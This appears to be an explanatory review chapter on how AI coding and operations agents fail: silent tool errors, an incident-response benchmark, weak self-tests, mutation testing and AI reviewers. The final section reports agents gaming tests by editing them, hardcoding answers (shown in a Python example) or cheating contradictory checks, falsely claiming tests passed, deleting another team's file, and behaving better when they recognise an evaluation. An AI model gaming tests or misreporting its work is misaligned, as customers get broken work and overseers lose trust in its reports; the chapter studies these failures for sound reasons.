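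This also explains why telling agents to be honest helps only in some cases. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studied agents that assert values their tools never returned. Adding one sentence to the prompt made this about ten times rarer. A similar instruction from Kaynar and colleagues reduced false answers from 15% to 6% after a denial, but the rate stayed at about 38% to 40% after partial results, because an agent cannot report missing data if it does not know the data is missing.

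*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes how silent failures develop in a personal assistant that runs all day, with about 40 scheduled jobs. Wu documented 22 incidents over eight weeks. In one, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and a logging mistake put the error messages in a file meant for news. The next model in the chain, whose task was to find themes in that file, wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models), and the system sent it to the user in a routine digest.

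An old automatic alert left in the chat history caused a different incident. The user asked an unrelated question about the system's design 36 minutes after the alert, and the model replied with instructions for dealing with the alert, including a change to the computer's security settings. In a third incident, a backup failed for 60 days. The operating system was silently blocking the diagnostic commands, so they returned nothing, and the people and tools investigating the failure recorded this as normal. Wu's remedy was to capture error messages separately and mark such results as "denied".

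Wu's study covers a single system with one human operator. Wu and an AI collaborator classified the incidents without an independent check, and the study omits failures that nobody noticed. The frequencies may not carry over to other systems, but the failure mechanisms require only ordinary conditions, such as an error message in the wrong file, an old alert or a blocked command.

A harness can catch some silent failures by asking the same question in another way. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found that 11 of 15 public research services failed silently in at least one way, for example by ignoring a misnamed filter. One returned a count 691 times too large. If $N$ is the number of records that match a description, a working service must satisfy

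$$N(A \text{ and } B) + N(A \text{ and not } B) = N(A)$$

Suppose an agent queries a service for the number of failed orders from Germany, but the service ignores the country filter and returns 400, the number of failed orders worldwide. It also returns 400 for failed orders from outside Germany and 400 for all failed orders. The first two counts should add up to the third, but they don't, so the harness detects that the first answer is unreliable.

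Warning the model about the problem was not enough to prevent wrong counts. Across seven open models, agents gave a wrong count in 74.0% of faulty runs with no check, 70.1% when the harness added a warning, and 1.7% when it withheld the number instead. For GPT-5.6 Sol, withholding the number reduced the rate from 89.4% to zero. The agent then usually reports that it cannot determine the count, which is generally safer than giving a wrong count before a change to a live system. On new kinds of fault, wrong answers still got past the check in 24.5% of cases.

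### Sixty faults in one run

*SRE-Marathon* tests whether agents can use their tools to keep a service running. About sixty faults arrive over an hour, and the agent isn't told when one begins, so it has to find them from a growing list of alerts. The faults come from a catalogue of 700 across two online shops and a train-booking site. Some are software updates that pass the service's own unit tests, such as a new price check that rejects valid prices below one dollar.

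The benchmark starts the agent every two minutes and gives it up to 110 seconds each time. The main runs last a nominal 90 minutes, with no new faults in the last 30. Each fault stays active four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removes it. On average, about six faults are active at once, though there can be up to eleven.

The agent has 19 tools. Ten read alerts, logs, metrics, source code and other information, and one files incident reports. The other eight support repairs, for example by restarting a service, changing a setting or rolling back a deployment. To repair code, the agent uses `propose_patch` to apply a change to a separate copy of the source, then `build_service_image` to build the package that Kubernetes will run, and then `submit_patch` to deploy it through the normal release process.

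Each fault can earn credit at three stages. The agent correlates a fault by filing an incident report that contains at least one alert the fault caused. It locates the fault by naming the exact service and the artifact responsible, such as a particular setting. It repairs the fault if the service recovers after its action and stays healthy until the benchmark removes the fault. The score is

$$\text{Score} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{d}{2}\right) \times \frac{C + L + R}{3n}$$

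where $n$ is the number of faults, $C$ is the number that the agent correlated, $L$ is how many of those it also located, and $R$ is how many of those $L$ it also repaired. Normally $d$ is 0. If the agent attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, $d$ is 1 and the score halves.

Suppose an agent correlates 40 of 60 faults, locates 25 of those and repairs 5 of the 25:

$$100 \times \frac{40 + 25 + 5}{3 \times 60} = 38.9$$

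An agent would score 33.3 for correlating every fault and doing nothing else. It can reach 38.9 while repairing only one fault in twelve, though a forbidden operation would reduce that score to 19.4. A repair without a correct diagnosis earns no points, even if it restores the service for customers.

*SRE-Marathon* compares ten methods. Nine use a language model, and each ran with both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The tenth, Runbook, is a script that responds to each type of alert with a fixed action. Keep-agent groups alerts by fixed rules and calls a model once per round for a diagnosis and a repair plan. RAG also makes one call per round but has the model group the alerts. ReAct lets the model choose its tool calls one by one, as Codex and Claude Code do. The table shows selected results.

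| Method and model | Correlated (%) | Located (%) | Repaired (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5 | 49.1 | 1.7 | 41.3 |
| Runbook, no model | 65.8 | 36.4 | 2.4 | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6 | 31.3 | 1.7 | 31.3 |
| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 69.4 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| RAG, Kimi K2.5 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2 | 13.8 | 2.3 | 20.4 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 14.3 |

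The best score was 41.3, and the script that used no model beat 17 of the 18 combinations that used one. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. Only Keep-agent took any fault through all three stages, which it did three times in total.

### Why repair lags behind localization

An agent needs one correct report to locate a fault, but to repair it the agent must also choose the right remedy, carry it out and leave enough time for the service to recover. Two runs with the same type of fault, a deployment that points to a nonexistent version of a program, show how little time the agent has. In one, Keep-agent rolled the service back three minutes after the fault began. Five minutes later the service had recovered, with two minutes left before the benchmark removed the fault. In the other, Claude Code identified the right service but first made two useless configuration changes and tried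 a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It made the correct rollback with two minutes left, which was too late.

Agents often applied the wrong remedy. For most methods, more than half of the actions targeted a service that was faulty at that moment, but few of those services recovered. ReAct with Kimi K2.5 took 46 actions, 44 of them on faults it never repaired.

Some agents attempted few or no repairs. As the faults accumulated, ReAct went from about 4 incident reports per round to more than 35, but the number of repairs it attempted stayed low. Keep-agent located 34% of the faults but did not then act on the faulty service. ORBIT correlated 77% of the faults and never carried out a repair.

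### Side effects of repairs

A repair can also make things worse for customers. *SRE-Marathon* measures this by counting requests that fail or take longer than 2.5 seconds:

$$D = \int \min\{1,\, e(t) + \ell(t)\}\, q(t)\, dt$$

Here $e(t)$ is the share of requests that fail at time $t$, $\ell(t)$ is the share that are slow, and $q(t)$ is the number of requests per second. If 20% of requests fail for a minute at 10 requests per second, $D$ is 120. The benchmark divides $D$ by its value in a run with the same faults and no agent. A level above 100% means that customers were worse off with the agent than without it.

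This happened in 7 of the 19 combinations. The levels ranged from 77.4% for the diagnosis method OpsMem with GPT-5.6 Luna to 150.5% for RAG with Kimi K2.5. Almost half of RAG's actions targeted services that had no active fault.

The measure is noisy, however. ORBIT took no action, so its level should have been 100%, but it was 92.8% with one model and 98.6% with the other. OpsMem with Kimi K2.5 reached 124.3% after only five actions in three runs. Either one of those actions did a lot of damage or much of the difference is chance. The benchmark makes only one recording without an agent for each comparison, so small differences mean little.

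A separate measure, intervention risk, is the share of actions that were forbidden or touched services outside the incident the agent was working on. No agent attempted a forbidden operation. ReAct had the highest risk, at 21.7% with Kimi K2.5 and 34.9% with GPT-5.6 Luna. RAG's risk was only 1.5% in the runs where service was worst. The measure compares each action with the incident the agent reported, so it can miss a harmful action based on a wrong report.

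### How far the conditions depress the score

These conditions are arguably harsher than real operations. Few teams face a new fault every minute, and engineers don't lose credit for a repair because the fault disappears after twelve minutes. An agent can save notes and continue in the next round, which makes the 110-second limit less severe. But building and deploying a patch can take minutes, which leaves little time to try a second fix.

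Shorter runs with fewer faults support the objection. Every fault in these runs stayed active until the end. ReAct with Kimi K2.5 repaired 50.0% of the faults when there were five per run and 18.3% when there were ten, compared with 0.6% in the full runs. In the five-fault runs, it repaired more faults than the 20.0% it located. The gap between locating faults and repairing them therefore seems to come largely from having many faults and little time. The evidence covers only one agent, with 30 faults in the five-fault runs, and other conditions also differed, including how often the agent ran.

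The total score changed much less, from 25.4 in the full runs to 38.9 with five faults. This is partly because a fault counts as located only if the agent gives the exact expected name for its cause. An agent that diagnoses the fault correctly but names the cause differently gets no points for the diagnosis or for the repair that follows from it.

The choice of models probably also matters a great deal. *SRE-Marathon* used two inexpensive models, neither among the most capable, to keep each run below $8. In SREGym's runs without noise, Stratus repaired almost twice as many problems with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as with Kimi K2.5. A score of 41.3 is therefore a poor estimate of what the best current agents could do. The ranking of the methods is also uncertain, since ReAct scored 20.1, 17.0 and 7.3 on the same application with three different schedules of faults.

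More time would not prevent every failure. In the runs with ten faults, the most common outcome, at 56%, was that ReAct acted on the faulty service but failed to repair it, even though no deadline removed the fault before the run ended.

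## Testing the agent's own work

After changing a system, the agent must check whether the change works. It cannot see hidden tests, and a live system has none, so it relies on self-tests. A false pass is a self-test that succeeds even though the work is wrong. In production, a false pass means that customers get the faulty change and the team gets a report that the problem is gone.

### A sound check on one bug fix

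When a search program crashes on an empty search, the agent first runs an empty search on the unchanged code to reproduce the crash. If the program doesn't crash, the agent has misread the bug report or is looking at the wrong version, and a test written at that point could pass without any repair.

Next, the agent works out the correct result from a source other than the code it is about to write. Here the developer's request is enough, since the program should print no results and return 0. For a tax calculation, the source might be an invoice calculated by hand. If the agent runs its new code and copies the output into a test, the test will pass even if that output is wrong.

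The agent then changes the code, repeats the test and checks that the test actually ran. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent that put an undefined name into a function of Django, a Python framework for websites. The program that started the tests needed the same function, so it crashed before reaching either test, but the agent still claimed a fix.

To find regressions, an agent has to test behaviour that nobody asked it to change. In another of Gao's cases, two models fixed how pytest, a Python testing tool, retrieves recorded warnings. Both replaced a comparison that accepted a family of warning types with one that accepted only an exact match. The two tests they had been given passed, but code that requested any warning no longer received one. The project's wider test suite caught the mistake, so in this case the models only needed to run more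 of the existing tests.

Finally, the agent confirms that the live service has recovered by repeating its searches there and checking that the crashes no longer appear in the logs.

### Releasing to a few users first

In production, the team can also run a test that no sandbox allows, by sending a small share of real traffic to the new version and comparing it with the rest. O'Reilly's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter by Google engineers, calls the part that gets the change "the canary" and the remainder "the control". Both parts run at the same time, so a quiet night or a general network problem affects them alike. This makes it much clearer whether a metric recovered because of the repair.

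Suppose the shop handles 100 searches per second, one in 500 is empty, and 1% of traffic goes to the new version. The canary then receives 3,600 searches in an hour, and the old code would have crashed on about seven of them. If the new version still had the bug, the chance of seeing no crashes in that hour would be below one in a thousand.

Rare new faults are harder to detect. If the patch breaks one search in 50,000, there is only about a 7% chance of seeing any failure in that hour. Google Cloud likewise distinguishes a bad release that makes a large fraction of requests fail from a subtler one that affects, for example, only requests to change a user setting. A gradual release also offers little protection when both versions write to the same database, because the canary can damage records that every customer relies on.

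### What a passing self-test is worth

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' self-tests with hidden tests. Each of its 73 tasks follows one feature of a real software project through two to ten stages. In one task, the agent first adds a function that starts a run, then one that starts a run and waits for it to finish, and then support for files. The agent receives one specification at a time and builds on its own earlier code. Hidden tests check every stage, but the agent never learns the results, and nobody repairs a failed stage before the next begins.

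Ten agents attempted all the tasks and ended 73.8% of their stages on a passing self-test. Only 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. When the previous stage had failed, the pass rate was 24.5%. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so the main difficulty is finding the error.

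The state of the earlier code predicted success much better than the self-test did. When the previous stage had passed, the next stage passed the hidden tests 70.2% of the time overall and 71.3% of the time when its self-test passed. When the previous stage had failed, the rates were 22.6% and 24.5%. Knowing that the self-test had passed therefore raised the expected success rate by only one or two points.

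Hard stages could distort such comparisons, for instance if agents gave up with a failing test mainly on the hardest ones. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared agents on the same stage of the same task. In the 161 cases where some agents ended on a passing self-test and others on a failing one, the average hidden-test pass rates were 52.9% and 47.9%. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so the ratio between the two groups is

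$$\frac{0.529 / 0.471}{0.479 / 0.521} = \frac{1.12}{0.92} \approx 1.2$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that the self-test gave no information. A test that passed 90% of correct work and 10% of wrong work would have a ratio of 81. At 1.2, a pass on the agent's last test should hardly change the opinion of someone deciding whether to deploy the change. The true ratio could even be 1, since Wang and colleagues report no margin of error for this difference.

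Earlier tests may still have improved the agents' code considerably. The figures cover only the last self-test, which came after the agent had repaired whatever those tests revealed. The faults that remained were largely ones its tests could not detect.

Failing self-tests were not much more informative, partly because of how agents handled them. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing test (87.5%), the agent said that the failure was unrelated or already existed. That can be true, and 45.2% of the stages with a failing self-test did pass the hidden tests. But the agent had run the same test on the stage's starting code, a simple way to check, in only 23 of the 321 cases.

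Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages where the agent's tests had covered every listed requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. The specifications stated the disputed behaviour outright in 34 stages, and in the other 26 it followed from the specifications or the existing code, so the agents could have known what the hidden tests required. They had tested the right things but expected the wrong results, or had left out a case.

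### Why the same mistake gets into the test

An agent that misunderstands a requirement usually builds the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied this problem in finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate by dividing them into small pieces. They collected 249 programs that agents had submitted as finished but that gave wrong answers, and looked for one or more weaknesses in how the agents had tested each program.

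| Weakness | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant cases missing | 73.1% | The agent tested only a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape |
| Only general properties checked | 70.3% | The agent took the symmetry of a matrix as evidence that its formulas were right |
| Same error in code and test | 28.5% | The agent misread a material parameter and used it in both |
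| Test changed to fit the result | 12.0% | The agent replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Code changed after testing | 6.0% | The agent edited a formula after its tests had passed and submitted it untested |
| Test too lenient | 4.4% | The allowed error was larger than the expected answer, so zero would have passed |

The shares cover only failed programs. Many successful programs may have had equally narrow tests, so the table does not show how much each weakness raises the risk. The classification also involved judgement. Three language models assigned identical categories to 104 of the 249 programs, and a fourth model chose the categories for the rest.

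An error shared by the code and its test is particularly hard for the agent to discover, because rerunning the test can only confirm it. Preventing untested late edits doesn't require better judgement from the model, since the harness can reject any code that differs from the version it last tested. In 14 of the 15 cases of untested late edits, the harness required only that the most recent run had ended without an error. When an agent changes a test to fit a wrong result, the submitted program is wrong whether the change was an honest mistake or a deliberate way around the test.

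An agent can also make the same mistake in its code and its tests, even one as small as a wrong name. In FeatureArc, 1,304 stages failed the hidden tests, and in 236 of them the hidden tests could not compile, most often because of a missing function, a wrong type or a similar mismatch. If an agent gives a function the wrong name, its own test calls the function by that name and passes, but other programs that use the specified name break.

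A wrong expected result in a test can also do harm before the agent finishes. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points out that the agent may start changing correct code to satisfy the faulty test.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents' checks reject correct work in *VerifierBench*. They asked 19 models to write a program for each of 222 tasks that accepts every correct solution and rejects wrong ones. These programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of correct ones. Most of the wrongly rejected solutions were rejected by programs that rejected everything, so a high rejection rate is a poor sign of quality.

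In one case from Yin and colleagues, an agent writing a check for repairs to Django decided to forbid changes to certain source files. When the agent tested the check, it correctly accepted a repair that edited `query.py` and rejected some wrong repairs. But it would also reject repairs that the task allowed, which edited an `__init__.py` file. Yin and colleagues call this "confirmatory self-testing" because the agent tries only solutions that already fit its assumptions, so more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake.

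Another agent wrote a check for a task in which a customer requests a credit card. The check listed the operations a valid solution could use but left out a harmless lookup of past disputes. The agent ran out of test runs before any correct solution had passed and submitted the check anyway, and the check rejected all nine correct solutions. More reasoning did not fix such problems. Raising GPT-6 Astra's effort from low to high changed its overall score by about one point or less in each of two harnesses, and it ran out of test runs far more often.

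Writing a check for every possible solution is harder than testing one's own patch, and Yin and colleagues chose these cases because they were failures. Still, the habit matters in ordinary repairs. An agent that tests the search program only with the inputs it had in mind while writing the fix will miss a search of a single space.

### Asking the agent to look again

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to look for faults in its own patch, but this did not help in a study by Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*. They had a 30-billion-parameter open model review each patch up to three times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 36.8% of the tasks, compared with 37.8% for a single attempt without review, and took more than four times as many steps. Between 78% and 85% of the reviews changed no code. The model rarely moved away from its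 first idea of where the bug was, so it mostly reread the same mistake.

Results with other agents are only slightly better. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) tested a second pass that followed written procedures for questioning assumptions. Over the same 500 tasks, the second pass fixed eight failed tasks and broke two that had passed. It also altered 86 patches that passed both before and after, and a person would have to read those changes again. In a comparison on 44 tasks, the agent solved 33 without review, 33 with the guided review and 32 with an ordinary review. The guided review averaged almost 14 minutes per task, and the ordinary review about 10.

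### Running the test with and without the patch

A more useful check is for the agent to run its test on the patched code and then on the same code without the patch. For the search program, the test must pass with the patch and crash without it. If it passes both times, it does not trigger the fault.

Mohsin and colleagues built a search around this comparison. The agent tried up to eight combinations of a place to edit and a way to repair it, stopped when a test gave strong evidence for a patch, and abandoned places where the test passed both with and without the patch. It solved 52.8% of the tasks. Eight ordinary attempts per task solved 46.8% and used about twice as many steps. Without the comparison, the search solved 47.4%, so most of the gain appears to depend on it. The comparison adds one test run per patch, which takes little time unless the tests are slow.

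The comparison shows that the patch changed the behavior the test checks, but the test may check the wrong behavior. Gao found an incorrect patch whose test failed before the change and passed after it. Programs often hold back output to send it in batches, and a `flush` command sends it at once. In Django, one object's `flush` command did nothing. The agent left it that way and made the object flush after every write instead. Django's official test writes, calls `flush`, writes again, and then checks whether a flush has happened at any point. The test passed because the writes had caused one.

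The patch failed when Gao cleared the record just before the `flush` command. It also crashed on outputs that support writing but not flushing, which had worked before. The agent had not written this test, so maintainers' tests can also produce a false pass this way. The general lesson is to record which operation produced the evidence. Gao's cases come from two fairly small models, and they show how such failures work but not how common they are.

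### Deriving the expected result separately

If code and its test share an error, catching it requires an expected result from another source. Hamdi and colleagues tried this by splitting the work between two agents. One wrote the program. The other received the task description and a compiled copy of the program that it could run but not read. It wrote the tests, and only it could approve the submission. It kept its tests from one version to the next and sent the first agent written feedback instead of the tests.

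In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program to calculate how rubber-like materials stretch, and its results matched a known exact solution almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra, as the tester, tried other loads and shapes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. After a first correction, four still failed. Astra then shifted the object's whole boundary by the same amount, which should have moved every interior point equally but did not. Fable traced the error to a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 tests that Astra had collected by then, and the hidden tests. The exact solution Fable had relied on was correct but covered too simple a case to reveal the error.

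With the roles reversed, Astra wrote the code and Fable tested it, and 79 of 85 submissions were correct. Hamdi and colleagues estimate the chance that three attempts in a row succeed at 88.8%. When each model wrote the program alone, in one response and without running it, the estimate was 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of a separate tester, because the pair could also run and revise code. Claude Opus 5, which could run and revise its code but had no separate tester, reached 77.1% in the same harness. Its 85 runs cost $38.54, compared with $65.72 for the pair's.

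The method depends on having an independent way to know the answer. Physics has many rules that can be used to check a result, but there are almost none for a request like "make checkout faster", and the tester can misread an unclear description just as the coder can. Skill at writing code also does not guarantee skill at testing it. Working alone, Fable wrote correct programs in 87.1% of attempts, the highest rate among 15 models, but only 49.9% of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. For Astra, both figures were about 82%.

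### Breaking the code to test the tests

An agent can also measure its tests through mutation testing, in which it deliberately damages the code with a small change, called a mutant, and runs the tests. If a test fails, it has killed the mutant. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, considers this technique especially important when one agent writes both the code and the tests.

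Suppose the repaired search program contains the line `if len(words) == 0: return 0`. One mutant deletes the line, another returns 1 instead of 0, and a third changes the condition so that one-word searches also return 0. A self-test that only checks whether an empty search crashes catches the first mutant but misses the other two. The agent can see from these two that it also needs to check the value an empty search returns and the result of a one-word search.

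Tests written for real projects have gaps of this kind too. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large software changes, used 1,688 mutants to examine its tests. The original tests killed 61.1%. Its developers then had agents write more tests aimed at the surviving mutants, and the combined set killed 96.0%. Tests that agents write without such a target seem to add little. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), the benchmark's hidden tests killed 77.1% of 1,962 mutants. Agents' own tests killed another 5.2% of the 1,962, all of which the hidden tests and the existing tests had missed.

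Mohsin and colleagues used mutants, which are wrong variants of correct code, to train a model to write better tests. In one example, they made eight mutants of a correct repair to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs. A test that checked only whether the reported error was gone caught at most one of them. The training rewarded tests that caught more mutants but gave no credit when a mutant merely crashed, so the model had to state exact expected results in its tests.

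Before this stage of training, the model's typical test script contained no such statements, and afterwards it contained 11. On a fixed set of repairs, its tests rejected 87.4% of the wrong ones, up from 73.0%, and accepted 80.0% of the correct ones, up from 72.0%. The model also solved 43.0% of tasks on the first attempt, up from 35.2%. Training that rewarded only correct repairs raised the first-attempt rate to 39.6% and barely improved the tests. However, only 41.7% of the patches that passed the trained model's tests were correct, up from 26.8%.

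Killing every mutant proves less than it seems to. If a share $\rho$ of all possible mutants would survive a test, the chance that it kills $M$ randomly chosen ones is $(1-\rho)^M$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share of survivors that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

$$\rho \le 1 - 0.05^{1/M}$$

Even if the test kills all eight mutants, up to 31% of similar mutants could still survive. To lower that limit to 5%, the test would have to kill 59 in a row. The calculation assumes that the agent has not already used those mutants to improve the test. Real mistakes also differ from artificial ones. The trained model's tests rejected 91.0% of mutants of a familiar kind but 74.0% of wrong repairs that other systems had produced naturally.

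The main drawback is time, since every mutant needs its own test run, and Barnes expects this to be the slowest part of a thorough test suite. Tests also can't catch a mutant that behaves the same as the original code, such as one that changes `len(words) == 0` to `len(words) < 1`. When a mutant survives, someone therefore has to work out whether a test is weak or there is nothing to catch. For a small patch, running a handful of mutants on the changed lines is probably worth the few extra minutes.

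### Separate reviewers

A second agent can also write tests or review the patch without seeing the first agent's history. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reports that when faults were planted in several services, tests written by a fresh agent found more of them than tests written by the agent that had built each service. The builder had often handled a subtle interaction correctly but not tested it, so a later change could have broken it unnoticed. The fresh agent used 67,000 to 126,000 tokens per unit of software, and between 0.7% and 2.3% of the tests checked for the wrong behavior.

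In this experiment, a verifier that used the builder's own model found more faults than one from another provider. Starting fresh apparently mattered more than switching to a model that might make different mistakes, though a stronger outside model might have changed the result.

*Adversarial Review* (2026) added a reviewer agent and a critic agent that questioned the reviewer's objections. This raised the share of solved SWE-bench Verified tasks from 71.6% to 75.2%, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. In one task, the critic led the agents to a shorter patch that fixed the cause rather than a symptom. In another, the agents exaggerated a speculative concern as they discussed it, and the patch went beyond what the issue required.

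*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI reviewers as a final check before new code is accepted. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed 90 Django patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. Stricter tests and a manual recheck showed that 55 of the patches were wrong. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests, but at high effort Opus still accepted 45% of the wrong patches, Sonnet 49% and Haiku 51%. At low effort, they accepted between 65% and 78%.

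False alarms were less common. Across all models and effort levels, the reviewers rejected 27 of 315 correct patches, or about 9%. Shen and colleagues counted about 17 wrong patches in every 100 Django patches that pass the ordinary tests. Given 100 such patches, a reviewer that rejects 9% of correct patches and accepts 45% of wrong ones would accept about 8 of the 17 wrong patches and 76 of the 83 correct ones. This would reduce the share of wrong patches among those accepted from 17% to 9%, but 7 of the 16 or so rejected patches would be correct.

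That is a real improvement for little money, since the Opus reviews cost about 9 cents each on average and the Haiku reviews less than half a cent. The 45% may also be too harsh, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue arguably did not require the behaviour that the stricter test checked. But a reviewer that misses close to half of the faults cannot replace a gradual release or a tested rollback.

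A reviewer's accuracy also depends on the evidence it receives. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, found that organised but unchecked evidence made reviewers catch more faulty patches but also reject more good ones. When reviewers instead received the results of the official tests, five of six improved on both counts, and two judged all 122 patches correctly. Those tests were also used to determine which patches were correct, so these results are an upper limit that no reviewer could reach in production, where such tests do not exist. As a substitute, Guo and colleagues used generated tests, which had to fail on the unpatched code before they were accepted as evidence.

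## Gaming the tests and reporting false success

Most of the false passes described so far came from agents that had misunderstood a task or tested their work too narrowly. But an agent can also cheat to pass a test, or report work it never did. In all these cases, the customer discovers that the work is unfinished after the agent has told the developer it was done.

### Three explanations for one broken feature

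Suppose a developer asks an agent to let a shop's customers sort search results by price. The only test for this searches for "red mug" and expects product 114, the cheapest, to come first. The test passes and the agent reports success, but customers complain that sorting doesn't work.

The cause could be an honest mistake. The agent may have sorted the prices as text instead of numbers, which would put a $10 mug before a $9 one. The red mugs in the test data all cost less than $10, so the test could not reveal this error.

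The cause could also be reward hacking, as in this function:

```python
def search(query, sort=None):
    if query == "red mug" and sort == "price":
        return ["mug-114"]
    return find_matches(query)

def test_cheapest_first():
    assert search("red mug", sort="price")[0] == "mug-114"
```

The function passes its test but doesn't sort anything. Customers looking for plates get them in the usual order, and those looking for red mugs now see only one.

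An agent may also write "all 212 tests pass" after running one test, or none. That report is unsupported even if the code is correct.

A reviewer can distinguish these cases without knowing what the model intended. They can see the special case in the patch and check the trajectory for which tests the agent ran. If the code makes a real attempt at the task and the report matches the trajectory, any remaining error is an honest mistake. An agent can also game the tests and report the result falsely in the same run.

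### How rewarding passed tests can teach the trick

With the all-or-nothing reward for passing every test, the function above earns exactly as much as a real sort. Suppose a model attempts a hard task 100 times. Two attempts solve it, six pass through a special case and 92 fail. Training makes all eight passing attempts more likely, and three quarters of them are tricks. If $g$ is the share of attempts that genuinely succeed and $h$ the share that pass by a trick, the tricks make up

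$$\frac{h}{g + h}$$

of what the training reinforces. The fraction is large when the task is hard, which makes $g$ small, or when the tests are easy to fool, which makes $h$ large. If no attempt ever stumbles on a trick, there is nothing to reinforce.

A model can learn a related habit when a language model grades its work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what a computer would return to an agent. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its grades without making the predictions more accurate.

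Researchers still know fairly little about how much each part of training contributes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers know more about when trained models use such tricks, largely because of a 2025 benchmark.

### ImpossibleBench: tests that contradict the request

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents tests that no honest solution could pass. It used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles. A language model altered the tests in two ways. A "one-off" change replaces one expected value. For example, a function that should find two matching numbers between 10 and 20 must now find three. A "conflicting" change adds a contradiction, such as requiring the same input to produce both 4 and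 5. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues kept an altered test only if it rejected both the project's original fix and an empty patch.

Agents had instructions to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had broken its instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles.

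Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests in the conflicting tasks, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. One Django test required a value to equal two different strings. GPT-5 passed it by putting the value inside an object that compares as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got around another contradiction by counting the test's calls to its function and returning a different answer on the second call.

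The 76% figure is a somewhat harsh measure, because an engineer who finds one test at odds with the description may reasonably suspect that the description is out of date. The conflicting tasks rule out that reading because no sensible program can satisfy them. Many engineers would delete the contradictory line, but the agents were told not to.

More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Cheating was also more common on tasks that were originally easy, which makes sense because in a large codebase an agent may need to understand a good deal before it can find a shortcut.

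### Rates for newer models

Newer models game the tests less often in some evaluations. *Reward Hacking* summarizes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's published account of a model's testing. On impossible coding problems, the model had a gaming rate of 37.5%, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Zhong and colleagues used different problems, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 2025 results.

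In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker gives 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest rate, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A Ukrainian account, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

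Gray Swan's definition of a hack covers more than fooling tests. In one of its examples, an agent asked to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. That was as much a destructive mistake as a hack, so small differences in the ranking are not a reliable guide for a team that cares mainly about honest test results.

Low rates may also partly reflect models recognising a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured a cheating rate of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5 across a set of tempting environments, although Gray Swan had found the two models equal. In one environment, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to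 53%. The line may simply have reminded Fable 5.2 to behave well, and peralice calls the results, which came from a couple of days' work, very tentative. Still, production prompts contain no such line, so 34% is probably the more relevant figure for that kind of task.

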